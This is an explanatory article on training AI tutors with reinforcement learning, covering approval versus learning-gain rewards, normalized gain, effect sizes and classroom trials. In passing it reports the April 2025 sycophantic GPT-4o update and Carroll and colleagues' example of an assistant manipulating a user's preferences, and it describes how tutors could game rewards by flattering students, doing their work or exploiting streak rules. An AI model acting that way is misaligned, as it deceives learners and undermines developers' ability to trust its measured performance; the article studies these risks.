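# AI tutors rewarded for learning, and the influence a learner has sanctioned

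## Why a tutor is a special case among AI assistants

An AI tutor is a program that talks with a student so that the student knows more or can do more afterward. Most new ones run on large language models. Developers first train these models on an enormous amount of text to predict how it continues, then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. General assistants such as ChatGPT run on the same models, and many students use them as tutors although they weren't designed for that.

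Someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet wants it fixed, whether or not she understands spreadsheets any better afterwards. A tutor's purpose is to change the student. If she leaves with a page of correct solutions but is just as lost on the next page, the tutoring has failed, even if she enjoyed it.

A student is solving the equation 5x − 3 = 2x + 9 for homework. She moved the 2x to the left without changing its sign, got 7x − 3 = 9, and arrived at x = 12/7, which doesn't work when she puts it back into the equation. She asks a tutor for help. The tutor could show her how to subtract 2x from both sides to get 3x − 3 = 9, add 3 to get 3x = 12, and divide by 3 to get x = 4. Instead, its first message asks what she could do to both sides so that x appears on only one of them. Her next attempt fails, and she soon writes "just tell me the answer". How a tutor responds depends on what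 its developers trained it to achieve, and the vocabulary for describing that comes from reinforcement learning.

### Reward, policy and horizon

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, explains it with a thermostat. The thermostat is in some state (the room is at 65°F) and takes an action (heater on or heater off). It then receives a numerical reward, which is 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The rule that picks an action in each state is called the policy. The policy starts out close to random, and over many attempts the training procedure shifts it towards actions that earned more reward. The designer writes only the reward, and the procedure finds a policy that collects a lot of it, which may not be the policy the designer had in mind.

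A tutor fits the same scheme. The state is the equation and everything the student and tutor have written so far, and the action is the tutor's next message. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next message. The reward is whatever number the developers choose to compute.

They also decide how far ahead the consequences of a message count towards that number. This is the optimization horizon. In symbols, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

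r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on for T steps in all. T is the horizon, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come.

The horizon T and discount factor γ can change which of two messages earns a tutor more reward, even when the student and the messages stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving the student the answer, "x = 4", earns 1 immediately and nothing later, while asking her a question earns 0 immediately and 3 two steps later, when she solves the equation herself. With T = 1, giving the answer earns more, 1 to 0. With T = 3 and γ = 0.9, asking the question earns more, because 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. If γ drops to 0.5, the question's discounted reward is only 0.75, so giving the answer earns more again.

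Today's assistants get much of their manner from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate replies, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the predicted judgment serves as the reward. In the standard form of RLHF, as Lambert describes it, each training episode usually covers a single reply. The model answers a prompt drawn from a collection, the second model scores the answer, and the episode ends, so the reward doesn't depend on what the student writes next. Developers can instead use a multi-turn objective, which rewards the model for a whole conversation or something longer.

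### Approval and learning as rewards

The natural way to evaluate an ordinary assistant is by whether the user approved, and clicking a thumbs-up button takes seconds and almost no effort. A tutor is more naturally judged by what the student can do afterwards, which is harder to measure. Someone has to test how well she solves equations with x on both sides before the tutoring, and then give her a new one, such as 7x − 4 = 3x + 8, with the chat window closed.

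The two measures often agree, since a clear explanation may both please the learner and teach her. They diverge when she asks for the answer. A tutor that gives it will probably get a thumbs-up, while one that replies with another question risks a thumbs-down, even if that question is what enables her to solve the next equation alone.

A well-documented case of approval used as a reward comes from outside education. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new training had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together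 weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not isolate the clicks as the cause, and it named changes to memory and to the freshness of the data as possible contributors. Before the release, a small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI went ahead partly for that reason, although some of its expert testers were uneasy. Because this trial also relied on users' approval, it was poorly suited to catching a fault that approval produces.

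In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would track satisfaction over a longer period, but it would still measure satisfaction rather than learning. A student can be satisfied with her tutor for a whole school year and still get the wrong answer, 12/7.

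Students' ratings seem to be poor evidence of teaching quality. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) analyzed some 10,000 student submissions and found that most measures of how well an AI tutor's feedback taught were weakly or inconsistently related to whether students rated it highly helpful. Students liked feedback that pointed to the next step more than feedback that only identified the mistake, so good teaching need not displease them.

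Many students want more from a tutor than answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, surveyed 330 pupils at three public secondary schools in China about what an AI tutor should do when they are stuck in mathematics. Of these, 65.6% chose hints that let them go on thinking, and only ten pupils (3.0%) chose to get the correct answer directly. In response to an open question, more than half wrote that such a tutor should never give the answer directly. These are questionnaire answers, and Li and colleagues did not observe what the same pupils type halfway through an equation. The student with 5x − 3 = 2x + 9 could easily have chosen hints if asked before she started, but a thumbs-up button records only her preference while she is working, when she wants to be finished.

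### Why a model trained to answer teaches badly

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives two reasons why language models make poor teachers by default. First, their pretraining text is full of questions followed directly by answers. Second, they are then trained with RLHF, whose single-step reward favours immediate help. A question that helps the learner three messages later looks like a refusal to help when a judge sees only one message at a time.

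In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven used the name "assistance dilemma" for a trade-off that every tutor faces. A student who gets too little help flounders, but one who gets too much learns nothing because the tutor has done the work. Standard training teaches AI assistants to favor more help, whoever is asking.

How far it does so is visible in data from an introductory AI course at an American university, where students did programming assignments with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The model's only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, sorted 14,637 of its replies to 203 students by how much of the task each reply left to do:

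| What the reply did | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Gave a complete solution, ready to use | 55.2% |
| Explained an approach that the student still had to apply | 40.3% |
| Hinted at a concept or at the place of an error | 0.3% |
| Asked the student to reason or to try | 2.0% |
| Gave no real help with the task | 2.2% |

The first figure is probably too low, because GPT-4o-mini itself did the sorting, and a check against human judgment found that it mislabeled full solutions as explanations far more often than the reverse. After receiving a full solution, students most often asked the model to write something else.

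It is unclear whether these students learned less as a result. Lee and colleagues tried to predict students' scores on three exams taken without the model. Knowing how much help a student had received barely improved predictions based on earlier marks and the kinds of messages the student had sent. But nearly every reply was an explanation or a solution, so the help varied little and any effect would have been hard to detect. The study is therefore weak evidence about how the model's behaviour affects people, though it is good evidence about how such a model behaves.

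*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Handshake AI, reports a September 2026 trial with 2,383 people and the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. For an hour, some participants prepared with one of 13 general-purpose models, some prepared with expert human tutors on a video call, and a control group watched unrelated educational videos. Everyone took a test before and a different one after, without help. The models had no special training as tutors and were given only two simple prompts, one for planning the lesson and one for teaching it. Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than the control group. They finished 0.58 points behind those with human tutors, well within the margin of about 4 points that the researchers had set for calling the two equivalent. The researchers could not establish equivalence on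 the verbal questions alone.

So these models teach badly when nobody has asked them to teach. A short instruction can change that considerably, at least for the people in this trial, who were mostly aged 18 to 23 and had volunteered for an hour of test preparation. Northcutt and colleagues also removed sessions that showed low effort, which quite possibly excluded some of the participants most like the student who just wants the answer.

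A tutor can get the mathematics right and still not give suitable help. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) put 20 models in the tutor's role with simulated students. Among conversations with correct mathematics, the share that left at least one of the student's needs partly or wholly unmet was 37.2% on one set of problems, 54.0% on another and 68.3% on a set of olympiad-style proofs. Scores for meeting those needs also fell from 84.9 out of 100 in conversations with two tutor replies to 71.0 in those with five or more, although a conversation may run long because it is going badly. A prompt cannot cover every judgment of this sort, which is one reason researchers such as Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, have turned to changing the reward and giving it for the whole conversation.

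### A change in the user, as danger and as purpose

An AI tutor rewarded for a student's learning is rewarded for changing the student, and researchers who study AI influence have mostly treated rewards of that kind as a problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that standard training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, although real preferences shift and an AI system can help to shift them. The paper imagines Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat more healthily. Developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health raises it more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

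Two of their definitions carry over to tutoring. A person's cognitive state is everything in her that affects how she evaluates an action, including her beliefs, preferences and emotions. A system influences her if her cognitive state develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. If a student's teacher would have cleared up the sign error on Monday anyway, a before-and-after test would therefore overstate the tutor's influence. The control group in the GRE trial provided the comparison that this definition requires.

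By these definitions, a good algebra lesson is influence. Once the student sees why 2x must come off both sides, she judges the tutor's next message differently than she would have without the lesson. One proposed remedy, an objective that Carroll and colleagues examine, lets a system pursue the user's satisfaction only if her cognitive state develops exactly as it would have without the system. A tutor that met this condition could not teach her anything that altered her judgment. Other researchers have proposed keeping systems short-sighted, so that they cannot gain from slowly reshaping a user. But a one-step horizon is the feature of RLHF that counts against a tutor's questions. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and name educational assistants among the systems whose main value may lie in influence.

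A safeguard strict enough to protect Alice would also leave the student with 12/7, because helping the student requires some of the freedom that harmed Alice.

A tutor might change what a student knows, how she works, and what she cares about. She may learn that an equation stays true when she does the same thing to both sides, and that this is why a term changes sign when it moves across the equals sign. She may get into the habit of checking her answer by putting it back into the equation, or of opening the chat window before she has picked up a pencil. She could come to want to understand algebra, to care only about the mark, or to prefer the tutor's company to that of her class. A test on a new equation measures her knowledge directly, but it measures her habits only as far as they affect her score that day, and what she cares about hardly at all. A policy trained over many conversations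 to improve that score could still change all three.

Sanctioned influence is a change in a person that she, or someone entitled to decide for her, has authorized. A student's request for help with one equation clearly authorizes a tutor to teach her the rule about doing the same thing to both sides. The request less clearly authorizes changes to her working habits, and it can hardly be read as permission to change what she values. A tutor's claim to be different from Alice's assistant rests largely on having this authority. The claim depends on what counts as learning, since a higher score can come from better algebra or from familiarity with the test. It also depends on what counts as teaching, since telling her that x = 4, drilling her on one type of question and talking her into a belief she cannot defend all change her too. Finally, it depends on someone being entitled to authorize the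 change. That might be her school, her parents or the student herself, whose authorization could be either the preference for "hints" she would have ticked on a questionnaire or the "just tell me the answer" she has just typed.

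## What learning gain measures

Suppose the student with the equation 5x − 3 = 2x + 9 takes a test of ten such equations before any tutoring and solves four. After the tutoring, with the chat window closed, she takes another test of ten equally hard equations and solves seven. Her learning gain is her post-test score minus her pre-test score, 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30.

That figure also includes the effect of anything else that happened to her between the tests, such as a lesson from her teacher. To isolate the tutor's share, researchers use a comparison group, made up of similar students who take the same two tests but get no tutoring, or a different kind. The estimated effect of the tutor is the difference between the two groups' average gains:

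(tutored post-test − tutored pre-test) − (comparison post-test − comparison pre-test)

If tutored students go from 0.40 to 0.70 while comparison students go from 0.40 to 0.50, the tutor's estimated effect is 0.20. The tutored students would probably have gained the other 0.10 without the tutor.

How much an AI tutor appears to improve learning depends on what the comparison students were doing. In the GRE trial, people with AI tutors gained clearly more than people who watched unrelated videos, but only about as much as people with human tutors. Both comparisons are correct, and a company could advertise either one.

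### Normalized gain

A student who starts high has little room to improve. If a classmate solves eight of the ten equations on the pre-test, her gain can't exceed 0.20 however good the tutor is. In 1998 the physicist Richard Hake proposed dividing the gain by the room that was left:

normalized gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

The first student's normalized gain is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. If the classmate goes from 0.80 to 0.90, hers is 0.10 / 0.20, which is also 0.50. Both students gained half the points they had been missing.

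Hake wanted to compare physics courses whose students arrived with very different preparation, so he collected results from 62 courses with 6,542 students (Hake, 2001, *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*). The 14 traditional lecture courses had an average normalized gain of 0.23, while the 48 courses that used discussion and immediate feedback averaged 0.48. Instructors volunteered these results and nobody assigned students to courses at random, so some of the difference may come from who taught, who enrolled and who chose to report. The measure became standard in physics education, and Macina and colleagues now use a version of it in the reward for an AI tutor.

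It is debatable whether the two students' equal scores mean they learned equally. Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024), in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*, defend the measure as an estimate of a learning rate. If teaching conveys some fraction of whatever a student doesn't yet know, both students learned at the same rate. But one student can now solve three more equations and the classmate only one more, and the last two equations on a test may be much harder than the middle ones. The classmate may also have learned to handle brackets and fractions, which these ten equations don't cover. This is a ceiling effect, in which a student near the top of the scale can learn a good deal without her score changing.

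Luck also affects normalized gain more when the pre-test score is high. On a ten-question test, one extra correct answer raises the gain by 0.17 for a student who started at 0.40 and by 0.50 for one who started at 0.80. A student who started at 0.90 gets a gain of 1 for a perfect post-test, 0 for one mistake and −1 for two. If the pre-test is perfect, the formula divides by zero. According to *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016), an individual's gain can fall to about −32 but can't exceed 1. In an average of individual gains, one student at −32 would cancel perfect gains by 32 others.

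Researchers get around this in several ways. Hake averaged the class's scores, then applied the formula to the averages. Macina and colleagues divide by the room for improvement only when the score has risen, and use the plain difference between the two scores when it has fallen. McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016) warn in *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, that averaging individual gains can give a noticeably different figure from Hake's method in a small class. They also warn that in most published studies, researchers don't state which method they used.

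The choice of formula can affect whether a course seems fair. Nissen and colleagues compared men's and women's results in 43 courses, and in 41 the men started with higher scores. Men improved more in 33 courses by normalized gain, but in 22 by a measure based on the spread of scores. Across classes, normalized gain also rose with the average pre-test score, which Hake had not found in his data. Nissen and colleagues call this correlation a bias, though a class that starts ahead may really learn more. Other studies disagree about whether the correlation exists.

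A class's average gain doesn't show which students improved. Zu (2026), in *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum*, describes two classes with the same average normalized gain. In one, students at every starting level improve about equally. In the other, most of the gain comes from students who began near the bottom, and some of the strongest get worse. Zu proposes ordering students by pre-test score and plotting the cumulative share of the total gain. For an AI tutor, this plot would show whether the tutor helps everyone or mainly the students whose scores are easiest to raise.

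Students who leave before the post-test don't appear in any of these figures unless someone looks for them. McKagan and colleagues note that some community colleges lose up to half of a physics class during the course. If the weakest students leave, the average goes up, and a tutor that frustrated half its users into quitting could look excellent based on the scores of those who stayed.

### Gains that nobody taught

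Scores often rise between two tests without any teaching. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) lists the ways this happens. People do better on a second test because they have taken the first, by as much as three to five IQ points on an intelligence test, even if nobody tells them which answers they got wrong. Children also grow older between tests, which the chapter calls maturation. Outside events can affect results too. In 1940, France fell while a researcher was measuring how Nazi propaganda changed students' attitudes, and the fall of France seemed more likely than the propaganda to have caused the change he found.

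Regression to the mean is a less obvious source of false gains, and it matters a great deal for tutoring because schools tend to give tutors to the students who are doing worst. A very low score usually reflects some bad luck as well as weak knowledge, and the bad luck is unlikely to repeat in full. Campbell and Stanley give an artificial example in which the average is 10 on both tests, nobody's true ability changes, and the two scores correlate at 0.50. Students who scored 7 on the first test average 8.5 on the second. If they had seen a tutor between the tests, the 1.5-point rise would have looked like an effect of tutoring. Regression also makes the best students seem to get worse.

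If students are assigned to groups at random, subtracting the comparison group's gain removes these influences from the estimate, because the comparison students also practise on the pre-test, get older, hear the same news and recover from bad luck. Many studies have no comparison group. *Single group, pre- and post-test research designs* (2012) reviewed 490 articles in education, of which 13% evaluated whether an intervention worked. About a quarter of those evaluations tested a single group before and after, and none of their explanations mentioned regression to the mean.

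### Effect size

A gain of six points could be large on one test and trivial on another. To compare results across tests, researchers usually divide the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely students' scores spread around their average. The result is an effect size, and a common version is Cohen's d.

Suppose a tutored group goes from 50 to 62 on a test marked out of 100, a comparison group goes from 50 to 56, and the standard deviation is 20. The tutored students gained six points more, so the effect size is 6 / 20 = 0.30. Without the comparison group, the researchers might have divided the full 12-point gain by 20 and reported 0.60. Both calculations are called effect size, so it helps to check which one a paper used.

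The effect size also depends on whose scores are used to calculate the standard deviation. Hake calculated a very large effect size, 2.43, for interactive courses over traditional ones. But he divided by the standard deviation of course averages, which is usually much smaller than that of individual students' scores.

Jacob Cohen, for whom the measure is named, suggested treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. On that scale, the tutor's effect of 0.30 is small. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that the scale is wrong for schools. According to the Center for Global Development, Kraft found a median effect of only 0.10 in randomized trials in high-income countries and would call anything above 0.20 large. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, later found that 36% of effects on standardized tests in such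 trials were below 0.05. An effect of 0.30 would therefore be impressive on a standardized test, but much less so on ten equations of exactly the kind the tutor had just taught.

### Which test, and when

Tests of learning differ in the problem they set, in when students take them and in what help they allow. For the student with 5x − 3 = 2x + 9, the choices look like this:

| What varies | Less demanding | More demanding |
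|---|---|---|
| The problem | 5x − 3 = 2x + 9 again | 7x − 4 = 3x + 8 |
| Distance from the lesson | Another equation on a worksheet | Choosing between two phone plans at home |
| Timing | As soon as the session ends | A month later |
| Help | The tutor's explanation still on the screen | No help at all |

She can pass the least demanding version by remembering that x = 4. The new equation requires her to use the method, and solving it is near transfer. For the phone plans, suppose one costs $9 a month plus $2 per gigabyte, while the other costs $5 per gigabyte with $3 off the bill. They cost the same when 5x − 3 = 2x + 9. The difficulty is that nobody has told her to use the algebra she has already practised. *Learning and Transfer*, a chapter of a book from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, calls the move from a school task to a setting outside school far transfer.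 Learning can also make later work worse, which is negative transfer. If she has memorized that "numbers change sign when they cross the equals sign", she may turn 3x = 12 into x = 12 / (−3).

Far transfer is hard to produce. In a 1901 experiment, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth found that practice at estimating the areas of rectangles did little to improve people's estimates for circles and triangles. Success with the equations therefore gives little reason to expect success with the phone plans, and a tutor that shows no effect on the phone plans may still have taught the equations well.

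### Performance and learning

Researchers would call the result of a test at the end of a tutoring session a learning gain, but by the definitions in *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), the test measures performance. The paper uses "learning" only for fairly permanent changes that support retention and transfer, and "performance" for what a teacher can observe during practice or just after it, which may fade. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention as keeping knowledge over weeks, months or years.

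A test given right after studying can miss differences in how much people will remember later. In a 1929 experiment, William Krueger had two groups study lists of words until they could recall every word. One group stopped there, while the other kept going until it had done twice as many study trials. A test at that point would have found no difference, since both groups knew the whole list. But when Krueger tested them up to 28 days later, the group that had kept studying remembered more.

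Some conditions help performance and harm learning. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a study for the British postal service, which wanted its workers to learn to type new postcodes quickly. Workers learned the keystrokes more effectively when they practised a little at a time over many days than when they practised for hours each day. More generally, repeating one kind of task in a block tends to produce quick improvement, but spacing the practice out tends to produce better memory later.

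Robert Bjork calls conditions that slow visible progress but improve retention and transfer "desirable difficulties". An algebra tutor could create one by mixing equations with other problems, or by returning to the sign rule three days later, when the student has half forgotten it. The student would make more mistakes that day. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) argued in *New Conceptualizations of Practice* that trainers wrongly assume that whatever speeds up training will also serve people afterwards. A developer who rewards a tutor for the score at the end of each session makes the same assumption. But not every difficulty is desirable, and a student who is stuck at 12/7 with no idea why doesn't need more.

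### Preparation for future learning

Even a delayed test on a new problem usually requires students to work alone. Bransford and Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, call this "sequestered problem solving", because test-takers are cut off from books, colleagues and feedback, like a jury kept from the news. People rarely work like that outside exams. Employers, for example, expect new staff to learn on the job. Bransford and Schwartz therefore propose also measuring "preparation for future learning", how well earlier teaching has equipped someone to learn something new when help is available.

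They and two colleagues asked fifth-graders and college students to write a plan for saving bald eagles from extinction. Neither group had studied the subject, and both groups' plans were very poor. Judged by an ordinary transfer test, the college students' extra years of schooling would have seemed to improve only their spelling. The researchers then asked what the students would want to find out. Fifth-graders tended to ask about individual eagles, such as their size and diet. College students were much more likely to ask about the ecosystem, predators and which specialists a recovery plan would need.

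Better questions probably lead to better learning, but this study didn't follow the students to check. College students are also older and were selected by admissions, so their schooling may not explain the whole difference. Still, the idea is easy to apply to algebra. Two students might both fail an equation with fractions that neither has seen before. Researchers could give each the same worked example, then a similar equation to solve alone, and see who succeeds. Because both get the same help, any difference comes from what they can do with it. A tutor that had taught one of them to study an example properly would get some credit for it.

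### What the scores leave out

A student could go from 0.40 to 0.70 and end up hating algebra, less sure of herself, or unwilling to question anything the tutor tells her. Even a test of preparation for future learning would detect these effects only indirectly. Schools care about these outcomes. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* reports that several school superintendents, when asked what they most wanted for their students, all said they wanted them to be able to learn for themselves and make their own choices.

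One argument for leaving outcomes such as interest and confidence out of a tutor's reward is that they are hard to measure accurately. Campbell and Stanley observed that people generally look better adjusted the second time they take a personality test, partly because they have worked out how to present themselves. A tutor rewarded for reported interest in algebra could raise its score by flattering the learner, much as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o pleased its users. Confidence is an even worse target, because how easy learning feels is often a poor guide to whether it will last (Bjork and Yan, 2014). A tutor rewarded for confidence would earn more by making every problem feel easy and avoiding desirable difficulties, which make learning harder at first but help it last.

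Rewarding an AI tutor for changing a student's values would also make that change an aim of its training, but a student who asks only for help with an equation has not given permission for that.

A tutor can still affect things that its reward leaves out. If endless drilling raises scores and kills interest, a reward based on scores favours the drilling. Macina and colleagues found effects of this general kind when they trained a tutor without naming any particular teaching technique in the reward. The tutor more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their reasoning, which is welcome. But it largely stopped withdrawing support and assigning independent work, because the benefits would have come after the single problem on which the reward depended. It also kept the original model's weaknesses in dealing with students' feelings.

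A reasonable compromise is to measure most of these things without rewarding them. Developers could check whether tutored students lose interest faster than a comparison group, for example by counting how many try an optional, unmarked problem, and withdraw the tutor if they do. They shouldn't keep picking whichever version scores highest on interest, because repeated selection would act as a reward.

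Willingness to question the teacher is a better candidate for the reward, because a student needs it to protect herself from the tutor's mistakes. An evaluator can also test it without a questionnaire, by giving her several worked solutions, some correct and some containing the sign error that led to 12/7, and seeing which ones she challenges. The correct solutions are necessary because without them a tutor could earn the reward by teaching her to object to everything.

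## Learning, success with help, and satisfaction

The student solving 5x − 3 = 2x + 9 could finish a worksheet with her tutor's help, feel sure that she understands equations, and then get the first equation wrong on Friday's test. A developer could reward a tutor for her success with help, her satisfaction, or her learning. The first two are much easier to measure, and they would be good rewards if they rose whenever learning did. Several trials with students let us check whether they do.

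### Success with help

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice, then tested them without help. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classes at a large Turkish school in autumn 2023 and lasted four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used "GPT Tutor", the same GPT-4 model instructed to give hints but withhold the answer. A comparison group practised without AI.

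| Group | Practice score, against no AI | Exam score without AI, against no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are percentages of the comparison group's average. If that group had averaged 60 marks on the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base would have averaged about 50.

Both chatbots greatly improved students' practice scores, but neither improved their exam scores, and GPT Base lowered them. An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Tutor's safeguards removed nearly all of the harm but produced no benefit. A developer comparing the chatbots by practice scores would have correctly chosen GPT Tutor, but would also have wrongly concluded that GPT Base was better than no chatbot.

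Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch to get through the practice problems without working them out. A practice score measures what the student and the model produce together. A stronger model can raise that score even if the student contributes less, so rewarding a tutor for practice scores gives it an incentive to do the student's work.

The trial was short and took place in one school, and students might learn to use such a tool better over a year. Other trials have found benefits from AI help. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly gave 274 people hints from ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group gained significantly more than the group without hints, although the two groups given hints did not differ significantly. Gregory Kestin, a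 physics lecturer at Harvard, built a tutor that reveals one step at a time and encourages students to try first. He credits its success to these rules, according to KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time*. But GPT Tutor also withheld answers, and its students learned no more than those who practised alone. Withholding answers seems to prevent a known harm, but it does not guarantee learning.

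### The feeling of having learned

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, students in the Turkish trial who used AI, even high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

The clearest test of students' judgment of their own learning comes from physics classes without AI. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory courses to a lecture or to an active class, where they worked on the problems themselves. Both groups got the same content and handouts, and the lecturers were experienced and popular. Students in the active classes learned more than those in the lectures but felt they had learned less.

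Besides learning, the questionnaire asked students how much they had enjoyed the class, how effective the instructor was, and whether they wished all their physics courses worked this way, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. The lecture scored higher on such questions. The researchers repeated the experiment the next semester with the same result, and almost 150 Harvard undergraduates took part. A developer who used those ratings as a reward would have trained an AI tutor to lecture.

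Students don't always underrate active teaching by the same amount, so a developer can't correct such ratings by adding a fixed number of points. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a randomized trial in which medical students attended both kinds of session and felt they had learned more in the active ones. They gave those sessions higher ratings on all four questions, which closely resembled the ones at Harvard. Experience may explain the difference. The medical students already had degrees, while the Harvard students had seen little of this kind of teaching at college, according to a summary Boise State University wrote for its teachers. A larger survey, reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, was consistent with the Harvard result. In classes with a lot of group activity,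 67.5% of students agreed that they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little. But the survey compared existing classes, which may have differed in other ways.

A tutor could also change how learning feels without changing how much the student learns. In *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to tell their students that mental struggle is a sign of deep learning. This is sensible advice for teachers whose students will later sit an exam. A tutor rewarded for the feeling of learning could say the same thing after a confusing explanation to improve its ratings. The instructors in the Harvard experiment did not try to persuade students that either method was better, so the ratings at least reflected the lesson, but a tutor trained on ratings would be free to try such persuasion.

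### Unaided answers, a minute later and a week later

An obvious improvement is to count only what the student does alone. Khan Academy, an American nonprofit that runs an online practice site, judges its tutor Khanmigo partly by "next-item correctness". After a student talks with Khanmigo about a problem, Khan Academy checks whether she solves the next problem on the same skill without help.

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy ran about 20 substantial experiments covering more than 15 million conversations, each comparing a changed version of Khanmigo with the existing one. Giving Khanmigo a summary of the student's recent answers raised next-item correctness by 3.4%. Having it point out prerequisites the student had not mastered and offer a short review of them raised correctness by 2.7%. Adding examples of other problems on the same skill had no effect. Khan Academy adopts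 a change if it has more than a 95% estimated chance of beating the old version and doesn't worsen other measures, such as mathematical errors or answers given away too early. Over many rounds, next-item correctness works much like a reward.

Success on the next problem without help is a far better reward than a practice score earned with the chatbot's help. But the next problem comes minutes later and uses the same skill, so success on it measures what Soderstrom and Bjork call performance rather than learning.

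*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) measured learning a week after practice. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, practised mathematics on a platform called NUMI. The study randomly assigned each student to one of two topics, with or without an AI tutor, and with or without a mastery rule. The rule kept students on an exercise until they showed they could do it by getting three answers right in a row. Students without the AI tutor could still see a worked example after a mistake, but, as FutureEd points out, it is easy to skim one and move on. The AI tutor took students through the solution in steps.

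The test a week later covered both topics, with one question for each type of exercise. *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), the plan for analysing the trial, explains that this makes it possible to compare how each student does on the topic she practised with how she does on the other. If she does better on the one she practised, her general ability in mathematics can't be the reason.

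More students reached three correct answers in a row under the mastery rule, but the rule did not by itself improve scores a week later. Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they were right more often on the questions they reached and needed fewer attempts to recover from mistakes. Students who had both the AI tutor and the mastery rule had the most promising scores on the later test, but their gain was only marginally significant and was concentrated in the first exercise of the practised topic.

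A streak of correct answers is weaker evidence of mastery than it looks, because a student can keep trying until she gets one. A student who has a 60% chance of getting each question right, and never improves, will still get three in a row after about nine questions on average. A classmate with a 90% chance will need about four. Both satisfy the rule, so a tutor rewarded for streaks could earn its reward with either student without teaching her anything.

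The test had only one question for each exercise type, so it may have missed a small benefit, and the practice was brief. The result is therefore weak evidence about mastery learning over a whole school year. But it shows that a developer can raise a measure of success during practice and find no improvement a week later. That is a good reason to also test the effect of higher next-item correctness after a delay.

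Some developers score the conversation itself. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check each conversation on a Dutch tutoring platform for 14 features, such as whether the student showed understanding, and combined the results into a score. With that score as the reward, they used reinforcement learning to choose which of 20 sets of instructions the tutor should follow in each school subject. With simulated students, the trained system averaged 0.694, against 0.647 for the platform's usual instructions. With 359 real high-school students, it averaged 0.565, against 0.569 for the usual instructions. Students went on to a formal exercise after 19.1% of conversations with the system in its normal mode, compared with 19.6% under the usual instructions. When the system sometimes tried other instructions, the figure was 28.1%, but that difference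 was not statistically significant. Because the trained system did not raise the reward with real students, the trial gives no reason to expect that they learned more.

### Choosing the next problem

A tutor can also affect learning by deciding what the student practises next. Researchers have used reinforcement learning for this since at least 2000, when Beck, Woolf and Beal tried it on sixth-grade arithmetic. In 2020 Bassen and colleagues used it to choose activities in a linear algebra course for Amazon employees. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list 31 earlier evaluations of adaptive teaching systems. They count the Amazon course as a success, but 12 of the 31 evaluations found no significant benefit.

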